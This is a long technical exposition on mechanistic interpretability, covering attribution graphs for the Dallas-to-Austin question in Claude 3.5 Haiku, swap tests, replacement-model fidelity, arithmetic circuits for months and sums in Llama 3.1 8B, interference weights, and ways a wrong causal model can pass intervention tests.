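The graph shows one value of each variable: Dallas, Texas, capital and Austin. The lookup from the state S and the relation R to the answer is a table with 50 rows and a column for each relation, and the graph is evidence about only one cell. The researcher fills in the other cells by assuming that the network treats other states and relations the same way.

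Without R, the mechanism would have to be "the answer is the capital of S", and the model would make no prediction for a question about the largest city. R also allows a swap that tests whether the copied features carry the state or the finished answer. Let the base input be the Dallas question and the source input be "the largest city in the state containing Oakland is", whose answer is "Los Angeles". The network should answer "Sacramento" if the copied features carry S, and "Los Angeles" if they carry the answer.

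### The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues first inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activation. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the network named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led the network to give completions that were not capitals. These results support treating the state and the relation as separate variables.

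Lindsey and colleagues then looked for California features in the graph of the same question about Oakland. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the network answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although for some that were not U.S. states, the new features had to be activated more strongly. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt, which is a reason to limit the domain of S to states.

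This is close to an interchange intervention but differs in two ways. The researchers chose the strength of the injection, whereas an interchange copies it from the source run. Both prompts also ask for a capital, so the prediction, "Sacramento", is the same as the source prompt's answer. The output alone therefore can't show whether the injected features represent the state or the answer, and that distinction depends on the features' labels.

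Interventions on CLT features can also confirm some edges by construction. Because a feature writes to several layers, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed. Within this range, the direct effects must agree with the graph. Only effects in later layers, including the change in the answer, can contradict it. The researchers typically try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, so the size of an effect is weaker evidence than its direction.

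Inhibition also doesn't set a variable to a definite value. On "36 + 59", Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6, and the network answered 98 instead of 95. The final 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. But inhibiting the features for the final 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would have given. A causal model of addition has no value for a missing digit, so it predicts neither answer. If the 6 were replaced with a 4 from another problem, the causal model would clearly predict 93.

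Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they caution that even in these, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms. The Dallas example is therefore good evidence that a two-step mechanism can occur, but it doesn't show how often one does.

### Swaps for what one graph leaves open

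The Dallas graph leaves at least six questions open, and each calls for a different swap:

| Open question | Copied into the Dallas question | Prediction of the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Do the other 49 states work the same way? | the state group from a question about each of them | the capital of that state |
| Does the group hold the state or the answer? | the state group from the question about California's largest city | Sacramento |
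| Is the relation separate from the state? | the relation group from a question about the largest city | Houston |
| Does the state group also hold the city? | the state group from a question about San Antonio | no change in any logit |
| How much of the answer bypasses the state? | the city group from the Oakland question, with the state group held at Texas | no change in any logit |
| Why did attention move information from "Dallas"? | none, because the prompt needs a second city | see below |

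The shortcut is easy to miss when the researcher checks only the top answer. Suppose the path through Texas adds 6 to Austin's logit and the shortcut adds 2. After a state swap from the Oakland question, Sacramento gets 6 and Austin keeps 2. The network answers "Sacramento", as it would without the shortcut, but Sacramento's lead is 4 instead of 8. If the researcher doubles the strength of the California features, the lead grows to 10 and the shortcut is even harder to detect. Swapping the city group reveals the shortcut, because Austin falls from 8 to 6 and Sacramento rises from 0 to 2. The causal model then needs a second arrow from C, directly to the answer.

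Frozen attention is a larger gap. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not that an attention head found the earlier "Aunt" and looked at what followed it. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)" but doesn't explain how the network recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless.

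A prompt with two cities can test whether attention selects the city used to answer the question. Suppose the base prompt is "Ann lives in Dallas and Bob lives in Oakland. The capital of the state containing Ann's city is", and the source prompt asks about Bob's city instead. The researcher copies only the attention patterns at the end of the prompt from the source run into the base run. If those patterns select the city, the answer should change from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The causal model would also need a variable for which person the question is about. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, cite a 2025 method by Kamath and colleagues for tracing attention through pairs of features, which could suggest what to include in that variable.

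Inactive features don't appear in a graph either. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features, so the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

### How closely the replacement model matches the network

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two standards for a replacement model. Reconstruction is how well a transcoder reproduces an MLP's output, and replacement is how well the whole substitute model reproduces the network's predictions. In the paper, a change inside the replacement model is also expected to have the same effect as the same change inside the network. Causal models need this property because a swap is such a change.

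Ameisen and colleagues tested it by perturbing one token's activation in both the local replacement model and the original network, with attention frozen in both. The perturbations were random directions, the directions that features read from, and changes to an earlier feature. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activation to find the effect. If Δ is the effect in the network and Δ′ the effect in the replacement model, the two measures are

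cosine similarity = Δ · Δ′ ÷ (|Δ| |Δ′|) and normalised error = |Δ′ − Δ|² ÷ |Δ|².

One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual effects was about 0.8, and the normalised error was about 0.4. For a single pair of effects with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the lowest possible error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The replacement model therefore probably got the size of the effect about right, and most of the error was in its direction. The discrepancies became much larger over later layers, especially in size, and larger dictionaries did worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause.

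They also removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the same order. So the graphs are fairly good at finding the important connections nearby, but less reliable for exact predictions across many layers. The path from "Dallas" to "Austin" crosses many layers, so the researcher should use the causal model to predict its output and test that prediction on the original network.

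Matching outputs is an easier standard. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that the replacement model of a network with 0.6 billion parameters gave the same top token as the network on 98.7 percent of test tokens. The paper concludes that a poor decomposition can't explain why it found no circuit for extracting information at that size. But the replacement model could still miss a mechanism, because two models can compute the same output differently. The 98.7 percent also isn't comparable with the 50 percent above, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded confident predictions.

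### Graphs that cover many prompts

A supernode may contain different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Likewise, the Texas supernode from the Dallas question may be incomplete for a question about Houston, in which case a swap between the two would leave part of the old state in place.

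Earlier work avoided this problem by studying a task over many prompts. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues connected sparse autoencoder features into a graph for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject, using gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output. They also improved a classifier by using such graphs to find and remove features that a person judged irrelevant to its task. The edges in these graphs are approximations because autoencoder features describe activations without replacing the MLP's computation between them. Transcoder features replace that computation, so the edges between them are exact within the local replacement model.

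*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a case in which researchers scored graphs by replacing the activations of everything outside each graph with their averages. The circuits they interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means that a circuit fully reproduces the behaviour. A good score for a large graph is therefore weak evidence that a smaller diagram drawn from it is faithful.

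*Circuit-Diff* (2026) merges attribution graphs for a single fact in several phrasings. It adds up each feature's scores over token positions, since these differ between phrasings, and divides by the median for that prompt. It discards features that move up under some phrasings and down under others, and combines the remaining scores with a power mean:

score = (average of Φ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Φ is the feature's score on one phrasing. With ρ = ½, the result rewards features that recur, and with ρ = 2 it rewards features that matter a lot on any one phrasing. For example, suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½ they get 1 and 0.25, and with ρ = 2 they get 1 and 2. The first setting is better for finding the members of a state group, because a member should be active however the question is worded.

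*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) suggests that such shared members exist. It traced the features behind probes for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment on 100 prompts each. The graphs differed in their peripheral features but shared a core, which was strongest for toxicity and sentiment and weaker for reasoning. Merging phrasings gives only one value of S at a time, so the researcher repeats the procedure for each state and combines the 50 groups into the whole variable, as with the days of the week.

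### Automatic grouping and swaps across 50 states

Open-source tools have made this kind of repetition practical. Anthropic released the *circuit-tracer* library, which computes and displays attribution graphs and lets users set features to chosen values to test them. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library and its connection to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers a library for training CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

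Grouping the features by hand can take one to two hours per graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model as the annotator, having it describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. The test used 100 graphs of Gemma 2 2B answering two-step questions, half with a U.S. state as the middle step and half with a country. The annotator found a supernode for that step in 97 graphs, and human review found the missing features in two of the other three. The annotator also sees the question and the network's top predictions, so it can work out which state or country to look for.

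Switching off the supernode lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised the probability. This shows that the supernode matters for the answer, but it doesn't test S as a variable with 50 values, because no other state was substituted. The instructions also allow the annotator to merge neighbouring Southern states into one group while keeping Texas separate. That is sensible for reading the Dallas graph, but a general model can't merge these states, since Louisiana and Oklahoma have different capitals.

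Arora and colleagues used neurons instead of transcoder features, so they did not have to replace the MLPs. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. They grouped neurons that had similar patterns on both measures over a set of prompts, so the groups apply to all of those prompts. They still had to choose the number of groups, and they chose 64.

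On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Zeroing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent, which fits the idea that R is separate from S. Zeroing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1 percent. The remaining probability for "Austin" could come from a shortcut or from neurons outside the group. Judging by its label, the group combines the city and the state, so a researcher would have to divide it before aligning C and S separately.

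Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, came closest to testing all 50 values. They measured how active each feature of a graph was on a few related prompts and grouped features by the words on which they were most active. For the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B, this put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83. A human annotation of the same graph grouped 21 features, with a completeness of 0.70. Birardi and Paulo then suppressed the features for one entity, amplified those for another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention change during the intervention.

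| Question | Pairs of entities | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 percent | 0.7 percent |
| author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8 percent | 0.0 percent |
| founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7 percent | 7.6 percent |
| first name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 percent | 1.1 percent |

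The random features were equal in number, had the same distribution over layers, and went through the same search for a suitable strength, so the search alone doesn't explain the success. Features chosen only for their influence in the graph succeeded on 4.2 percent of the state pairs.

These are still not success rates for S, because Birardi and Paulo tried changing the city, the state, the answer and every combination of the three for each pair, and counted the pair as a success if any of the seven worked. A change to the answer features can produce the right capital even if the network has no state variable. When a swap failed, they also searched for a stronger amplification. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska hardly ever worked as targets, probably because Gemma often fails to name their capitals even without an intervention. These states belong outside the domain of a causal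 model of this network.

The relevant swap for S itself changes only the state group, copies that group's strength from the source prompt, and uses a question about a different relation as the source prompt. None of the experiments on the Dallas question combined all three conditions.

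## Structure that is present but not used in the computation

A feature can be active on the Dallas question without affecting the answer. When researchers report a pattern inside a network, they may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | How a researcher checks it | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The structure is in the weights | reads the weight matrices | the inputs that bring it into play may never occur, or another path may cancel it |
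| The structure appears in the activations | runs the network on a sample of inputs and looks for it, for example with a probe | later layers may ignore it |
| The output depends on the structure | removes or swaps it on those inputs | the output may not depend on it for other inputs |

### The sixth frequency

The smallest example is the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues. Its embedding has six sizeable frequencies, and later layers appear to use only five. The embedding weights carry the sixth into the activations, but the matrix that maps neurons to logits has no significant component at that frequency. Removing the frequency from the logits did not raise the loss.

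Both checks concern only waves in the logits, so they do not rule out that the sixth frequency influences the answer through another frequency. A neuron that receives a wave of one frequency can produce a wave of twice that frequency, because cos²(*x*) = ½ + ½ cos(2*x*).

The training settings suggest that the sixth wave may have a small effect. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the optimizer shrinks every weight by 0.1 percent on each pass through the data. A wave that no longer affected the loss would fall to less than a twenty-thousandth of its size within 10,000 passes. Training lasted 40,000 passes, and the clean-up of the memorised solution ended at about pass 14,000, so something in the loss was probably still keeping the sixth wave from decaying. The effect could be tiny, because the optimizer rescales gradients and even a very small one can offset the decay.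 The sixth-frequency swap in the earlier test protocol would settle this.

### Adding months

Engels and colleagues reported that Llama 3 8B uses its circle of months to add months. On that account, the model would answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving half a turn around the circle, much as the modular-addition network adds angles.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the idea on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and gave it plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. It got 97.2 percent of the plain sums right. On the calendar questions, its accuracy depended heavily on whether the answer passed the end of the cycle:

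| Task | Offsets within one cycle | All offsets | Answer before the end of the cycle | Answer past the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| months | 81.9 percent | 65.3 percent | 100 percent | 55.0 percent |
| weekdays | 91.8 percent | 71.4 percent | 95.2 percent | 64.9 percent |
| hours | 97.0 percent | 70.8 percent | 100 percent | 60.6 percent |

If Llama added months by rotating around a circle, adding four months should be as easy from November as from January, because a circle has no beginning. The drop is a first sign that Llama is doing something else.

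To find where the computation happens, Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately for the starting month, the offset and the answer, at the last token of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps on new pairs had an IIA of 93.4 percent for the starting month and 97.5 percent for the offset. Just after this MLP, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and swaps of the answer had an IIA of 85.2 percent. The MLP in layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The same layer stood out for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

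Feucht and colleagues then looked for the month circle at that point by fitting probes to the five leading principal components of the activations. The probes recovered the circle across the layers at the token that names the month, but at the last token, where the inputs are combined, they did not reliably find a circle before layers 22 to 25. This alone is weak evidence that the circle is absent, since it could lie outside the five components.

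### Two causal models of the same answers

Swaps between different tasks gave stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama on "6+8=" and copied part of its activation at the last token into a question about months. They used the subspaces that DAS had found for the answers to the two tasks. They had trained these subspaces on each task separately, so they had not tuned them for the transfer. They also copied from questions about months into sums.

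The two causal models below give the same answers to every question about months. M is the starting month's position on the circle (0 to 11), K is its number in the year (1 to 12), and N is the offset.

| | Rotation on the month circle | Ordinary addition, then conversion | Result in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | answer = month at position M + N mod 12 | S = K + N; answer = month number S mod 12 | |
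| Values of the combined variable | 12 months | sums from 2 to 36 | |
| Swap the combined variable between two questions about months | the source's answer | the source's answer | the source's answer in 85.2 percent of swaps |
| Copy from "6+8=" into a question about months | no prediction, since 14 is not a month | February | February, with a success rate for months close to Llama's normal accuracy |
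| Copy from "two months after January" and "three months after December" into sums | the same effect, since both answers are March | 3 and 15 | different numbers, matching the sums |
| Accuracy past the end of the year | no different | possibly lower, because of the conversion | lower |

The comparison of 3 and 15 matters most. Any variable with only twelve values fails it, whether or not the values lie on a circle. Ordinary swaps between questions about months could not reveal this, because 3 and 15 lead to the same month. The variable "answer month" is too coarse, but this error appears only when the domain includes sums.

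Feucht and colleagues write a single version of the second model for all four tasks by adding a variable for the cycle length: 7 for weekdays, 12 for months, 24 for hours and infinity for plain sums. As written, the formula gives December the remainder 0, so its table of month names needs an entry for 0. When they copied a sum into a month question, Llama answered with a month, which suggests that the cycle length comes from the question and not from the copied state. They didn't study how Llama converts the sum into a month, so the causal model's lookup table for this step has no known counterpart in the network.

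Success rates were well below 100 percent. Copying sums into calendar questions at layer 18 gave the predicted answer in at least 40 percent of cases for all three tasks, compared with 4 to 14 percent for guessing. Copying from months into sums gave the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never raised the probability of a month.

Feucht and colleagues call these answers an echo. After a copy from "six months after August", the probability of 114 rises along with that of 14, and sometimes exceeds it. They suggest that Llama does not represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions, where the sums are always small. This is consistent with how Llama represents numbers, on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each period divides 100, so 14 and 114 sit at the same place on every circle.

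Llama often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong. For month questions it answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", copying its activations into an addition problem produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63 percent of interventions. The rate for all questions was about the same, so many of the errors probably arise when the model converts the sum to a month. The rotation model has no variable that could be right while the month is wrong.

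### Weekdays and steering

The evidence is less consistent for weekdays. The written causal model numbers Monday as 1, but the swaps fit only if Monday counts as 5. Feucht and colleagues took this shift from swaps out of weekday questions and used it to predict swaps into them. It predicted those reasonably well, which gives it some independent support. In a later experiment, however, the best results came from counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days.

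In that later experiment, they tested the number circles themselves. They trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the total at each period, then changed the activations in calendar questions so that each circle pointed to a chosen sum. For example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 in "What month is four months after March?" should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, the edits moved probability to the intended answers in every task, even though the probes had not been trained on calendar questions.

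But Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Steering also largely failed on "three months after January", though it worked well on "seven months after January". They conclude that these features may not fully override the later computation. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where part of the team works, calls the story compelling but incomplete for the same reason. The experiment shows that an enlarged number circle can change the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the circles determine the answer at their normal size. The swaps between tasks don't have this problem, because they copied activations at their natural strength.

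The swaps are evidence against the claim that Llama adds by rotating around the month circle, but they don't show that the circle is useless. Intervening at the token that names the month would change the answer under both causal models, because the information about the month has to come from there. The circle that appears at the last token in layers 22 to 25 could still help write the answer, and its role needs a separate test.

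### Neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to individual neurons in the MLP of layer 18. For each neuron, they calculated how much of the vector it writes to the residual stream lies in the DAS subspace for the answer. A score of 1 means all of it does, and a random vector would score about 0.06 for a subspace with 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. They set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP, passed it for plain addition. These 28 included all 16 neurons that passed for months, all 15 for weekdays, and all but one for hours.

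The next table gives the accuracy with the 28 neurons set to zero, and with all other neurons in that MLP set to zero instead. For the calendar questions, it covers offsets within one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons left | The 28 neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| months | 81.3 percent | 77.8 percent | 36.8 percent |
| weekdays | 91.8 percent | 89.8 percent | 40.8 percent |
| hours | 93.1 percent | 80.6 percent | 50.7 percent |
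| plain addition | 94.6 percent | 86.4 percent | 24.1 percent |

The neurons therefore account for most, but not all, of this MLP's contribution. With only the 28 neurons left, most of the new errors in plain addition occurred when both numbers were large, so the threshold probably missed some neurons with long periods.

The 28 neurons fall into groups. Each group's activity repeats with one period as the sum grows, and the group writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 neurons write vectors that add up to one pointing to 2 on the period-5 circle, because 22 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. The other groups compute the remainder for their own periods in the same way.

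Llama's MLP makes this kind of calculation fairly easy. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth variant of ReLU, and multiplies the results. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the offset. In one period-5 neuron, the first sum is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron's output therefore depends on the starting hour and the offset together. In plain addition, both weighted sums depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

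Short periods help for much the same reason that the modular-addition network uses several frequencies. The circle with period 100 could in principle distinguish all the sums in a calendar question, but neighbouring numbers lie very close together on it. Two of the neurons separate odd sums from even ones, and removing only these two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

### Earlier accounts of addition in language models

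Zhou, Fu and colleagues had already found the same periods in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it answered 99.74 percent of new ones correctly. They then converted the output of each MLP and attention layer into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520. A Fourier transform over those numbers showed strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLPs also produced strong waves with long periods, which favour all numbers near the answer. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is only about 0.007 percent lower at 109, so the long waves locate the answer roughly and the short ones pick out the exact number.

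Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long waves (those with periods above about 10) or the short waves from the outputs of the MLPs, the attention layers, or both.

| Waves removed | From the MLPs | From the attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 35.9 percent | 99.1 percent | 5.9 percent |
| short | 98.1 percent | 78.4 percent | 27.1 percent |

Short waves are clearly present in the MLPs. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favours even numbers when the answer is even. Removing the short waves from every MLP lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points, but removing them after the attention layers have lost theirs lowers it by another 51 points (last column). The MLPs' short waves act partly as a backup. Removing one part at a time can therefore miss structure that the network uses, because the effect of removing a part can depend on whether the rest of the network is intact.

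The mistakes support the division of labour. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was usually right. Without the short waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues also found the waves in the number embeddings of several pre-trained models. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on addition from random starting weights, and it reached 53.95 percent accuracy. With the pre-trained embeddings held fixed, it reached 100 percent from each of five random starts. When this second training began, the periodic structure was already in the weights and activations, but the randomly initialized layers could not yet use it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the periodic structure, because pre-trained embeddings also carry other information, including the rough size of the number.

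For closed models, researchers can see only the answers. All of GPT-4's errors on these sums were multiples of 10, as were 87 percent of those of Google's PaLM 2. This fits the Fourier account, but also any other method that works out the last digit separately, including column addition with a carrying mistake.

Other studies describe the mechanism differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, adds numbers with a version of the clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) argued that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers.

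These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the description depends on how many neurons a researcher groups together. A single period-5 neuron in Llama looks like a heuristic because it responds to a simple pattern and can't determine the sum on its own. The whole group looks like one circle of a clock because its combined output points to the sum's position. Neurons that multiply periodic readings of the two inputs also supply the kind of products that the clock requires.

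Zhou and colleagues assign the last digit mainly to the attention layers of GPT-2-XL, while Feucht and colleagues find that an MLP computes it in Llama. The two networks differ in architecture and training, and Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not extend beyond Llama 3.1 8B. Whether each circle in Llama follows the clock formula is a separate question, which a researcher could test by measuring whether a circle's strength varies with the difference between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts.

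### Why weights mislead in larger networks

Nanda and colleagues could read an algorithm from weights because their network relied on only ten directions in its neurons and they could run it on all 12,769 possible inputs. Language models have far more features than dimensions, which makes their weights much harder to read.

The weight behind an edge in an attribution graph, which Anthropic's researchers call a virtual weight, measures how closely the direction one feature writes to the residual stream aligns with the direction another feature reads from it. If features outnumber dimensions, some pairs have a nonzero weight only because there are too few dimensions to keep all the directions perpendicular. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic.

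Suppose a network has to store three features in two dimensions and then recover them. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the weight from each feature to itself is 1 and the weight to each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the network computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into the correct values 1, 0 and 0. The output would be the same if the negative weights were zero. A researcher who saw only the weights might conclude that the network has learned to make each feature suppress the others.

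Olah and colleagues trained small networks of this kind. When they trained the same network twice from different random starts, the useful weights matched across the runs and the interference weights did not, so comparing runs is one way to tell them apart. Size is a poor guide because in a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size and no threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

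*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It rewrote the network as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. In one example, the network has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest weight leading directly from "IN" to the logits favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

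The study scored each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the predicted probabilities, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(*a*),

where *a* lists what the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those numbers under the network's predicted probabilities. Suppose a weight adds 2 to one token's logit. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the weight scores 0.5 on this input, and if the probability is 0.001, it scores 0.002. A large weight to a token that other paths make very unlikely therefore has little effect. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, and what effect it had was harmful.

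Large weights can be helpful or misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. In a sample of weights, nearly all of the most effective ones were helpful, while only some of the moderately effective ones were.

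Even an effective weight describes only one path, and another path may cancel it. One feature was active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest direct inputs depended on position in the text, but the attention heads supplied almost exactly opposite inputs, so the two summed to a nearly constant amount. A researcher who looked only at the direct weights might have wrongly concluded that the feature tracked position. Other information from attention made the feature respond to code, and the direct weights from spaces and other blank tokens kept it inactive on those tokens.

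Attention is a further difficulty because its patterns change with the input. The weights determine what a head copies from a token it attends to, but how much it attends to that token depends on the tokens present. In the modular-addition network, Nanda and colleagues could describe each head's attention with a formula for all pairs of inputs. A language model has too many possible texts to list the attention patterns for each one.

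Some connections are never used. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together over millions of tokens. Attribution graphs leave these out because an inactive feature has no edges. Olah and colleagues say they studied such graphs mainly to avoid interference weights.

Removing the idle weights helps only partly. In the small transformer, removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, many times the network's parameter count. In a random sample of virtual weights, 47.6 percent had a positive average helpfulness, although for many of them the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The study concludes that the features themselves may be the wrong units, and that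 the same network might look much sparser with a different set of features.

### What weights show about untried inputs

Weights also contain information that no sample of activations can provide. Suppose the training data in the three-feature example never activates the first two features together. The network then recovers the features perfectly on every sampled input, and the weights of −0.5 have no visible effect. If a new input activates both features with strength 1, each comes out at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A researcher can predict this failure from the weights without running the input.

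The earlier hand-built network that compares two pairs of objects is right on every input made of zeros and ones, but its weights likewise show which other inputs it gets wrong.

Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. An attacker could look for text that activates two features that don't occur together in ordinary text, so that a normally unused weight between them affects the computation. The note reports no experiment on this hypothesis. If it is right, whether a researcher may discard these weights depends on the purpose. Discarding them makes the network's normal behaviour easier to describe, but the description could miss the behaviour an attacker would look for. Olah and colleagues think the weights can probably be ignored for AI alignment (whether a system pursues the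 goals its developers intend), but they aren't fully convinced.

A researcher cannot determine from the weights alone which internal states an input can produce. Two features may be strongly connected but never active together, because whatever activates one always switches off the other. The researcher can use the weights to choose a pair to test, search for an input that activates both features, and run the network on it. If the search succeeds, the causal model must either predict the network's output for that input or exclude the input from its domain.

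## How a wrong causal model passes the tests, and how failures improve it

Even a causal model that makes a prediction for every input in its domain can pass swap tests for reasons unrelated to how the network works. The swaps may be too easy, or the alignment may supply something the network lacks. A correct model can also fail because the researcher looked for its variables in the wrong place.

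### Swaps that cannot fail

Suppose a network outputs "true" when (A and B) or C holds, where A, B and C are conditions that an input can meet. The hypothesis is that one location carries D, the value of (A and B). Rival hypotheses are that the location carries the final answer, or that it carries nothing the network uses. The table shows the answer each hypothesis predicts after a swap, with T for true and F for false.

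| Base (A, B, C) | Source (A, B, C) | Location carries D | Location carries the final answer | Location carries nothing | Rivals the swap can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, F, T | T, T, F | T | T | T | neither |
| F, F, F | T, T, F | T | T | F | carries nothing |
| F, F, F | F, F, T | F | T | F | carries the final answer |
| T, T, F | F, F, T | F | T | T | both |

In the first row, C is true in the base input, so the answer stays "true" whatever the researcher copies. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, the answer should change in only 3 of 16 random swaps on average. Swapping a location that carries no relevant information would leave the answer unchanged, which is correct in the other 13, so that location would have an IIA of 0.81.

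If the researcher counts only the swaps that should change the answer, that score falls to zero, but a location that carries the final answer would still pass 75 percent of them. Fewer than 5 percent of random pairs rule out both rivals, so the researcher has to construct such pairs. The same problem arose when the clock and pizza models both predicted the answer 20 after a swap.

### A direction that opens a dormant pathway

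DAS looks for directions that make the network produce the predicted output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can find a direction that affects the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

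If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units adds 2 to each of them. This gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's value. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap moves part of that difference into the second unit, which affects the output. No ordinary input does this. Copying both units in full from the source gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

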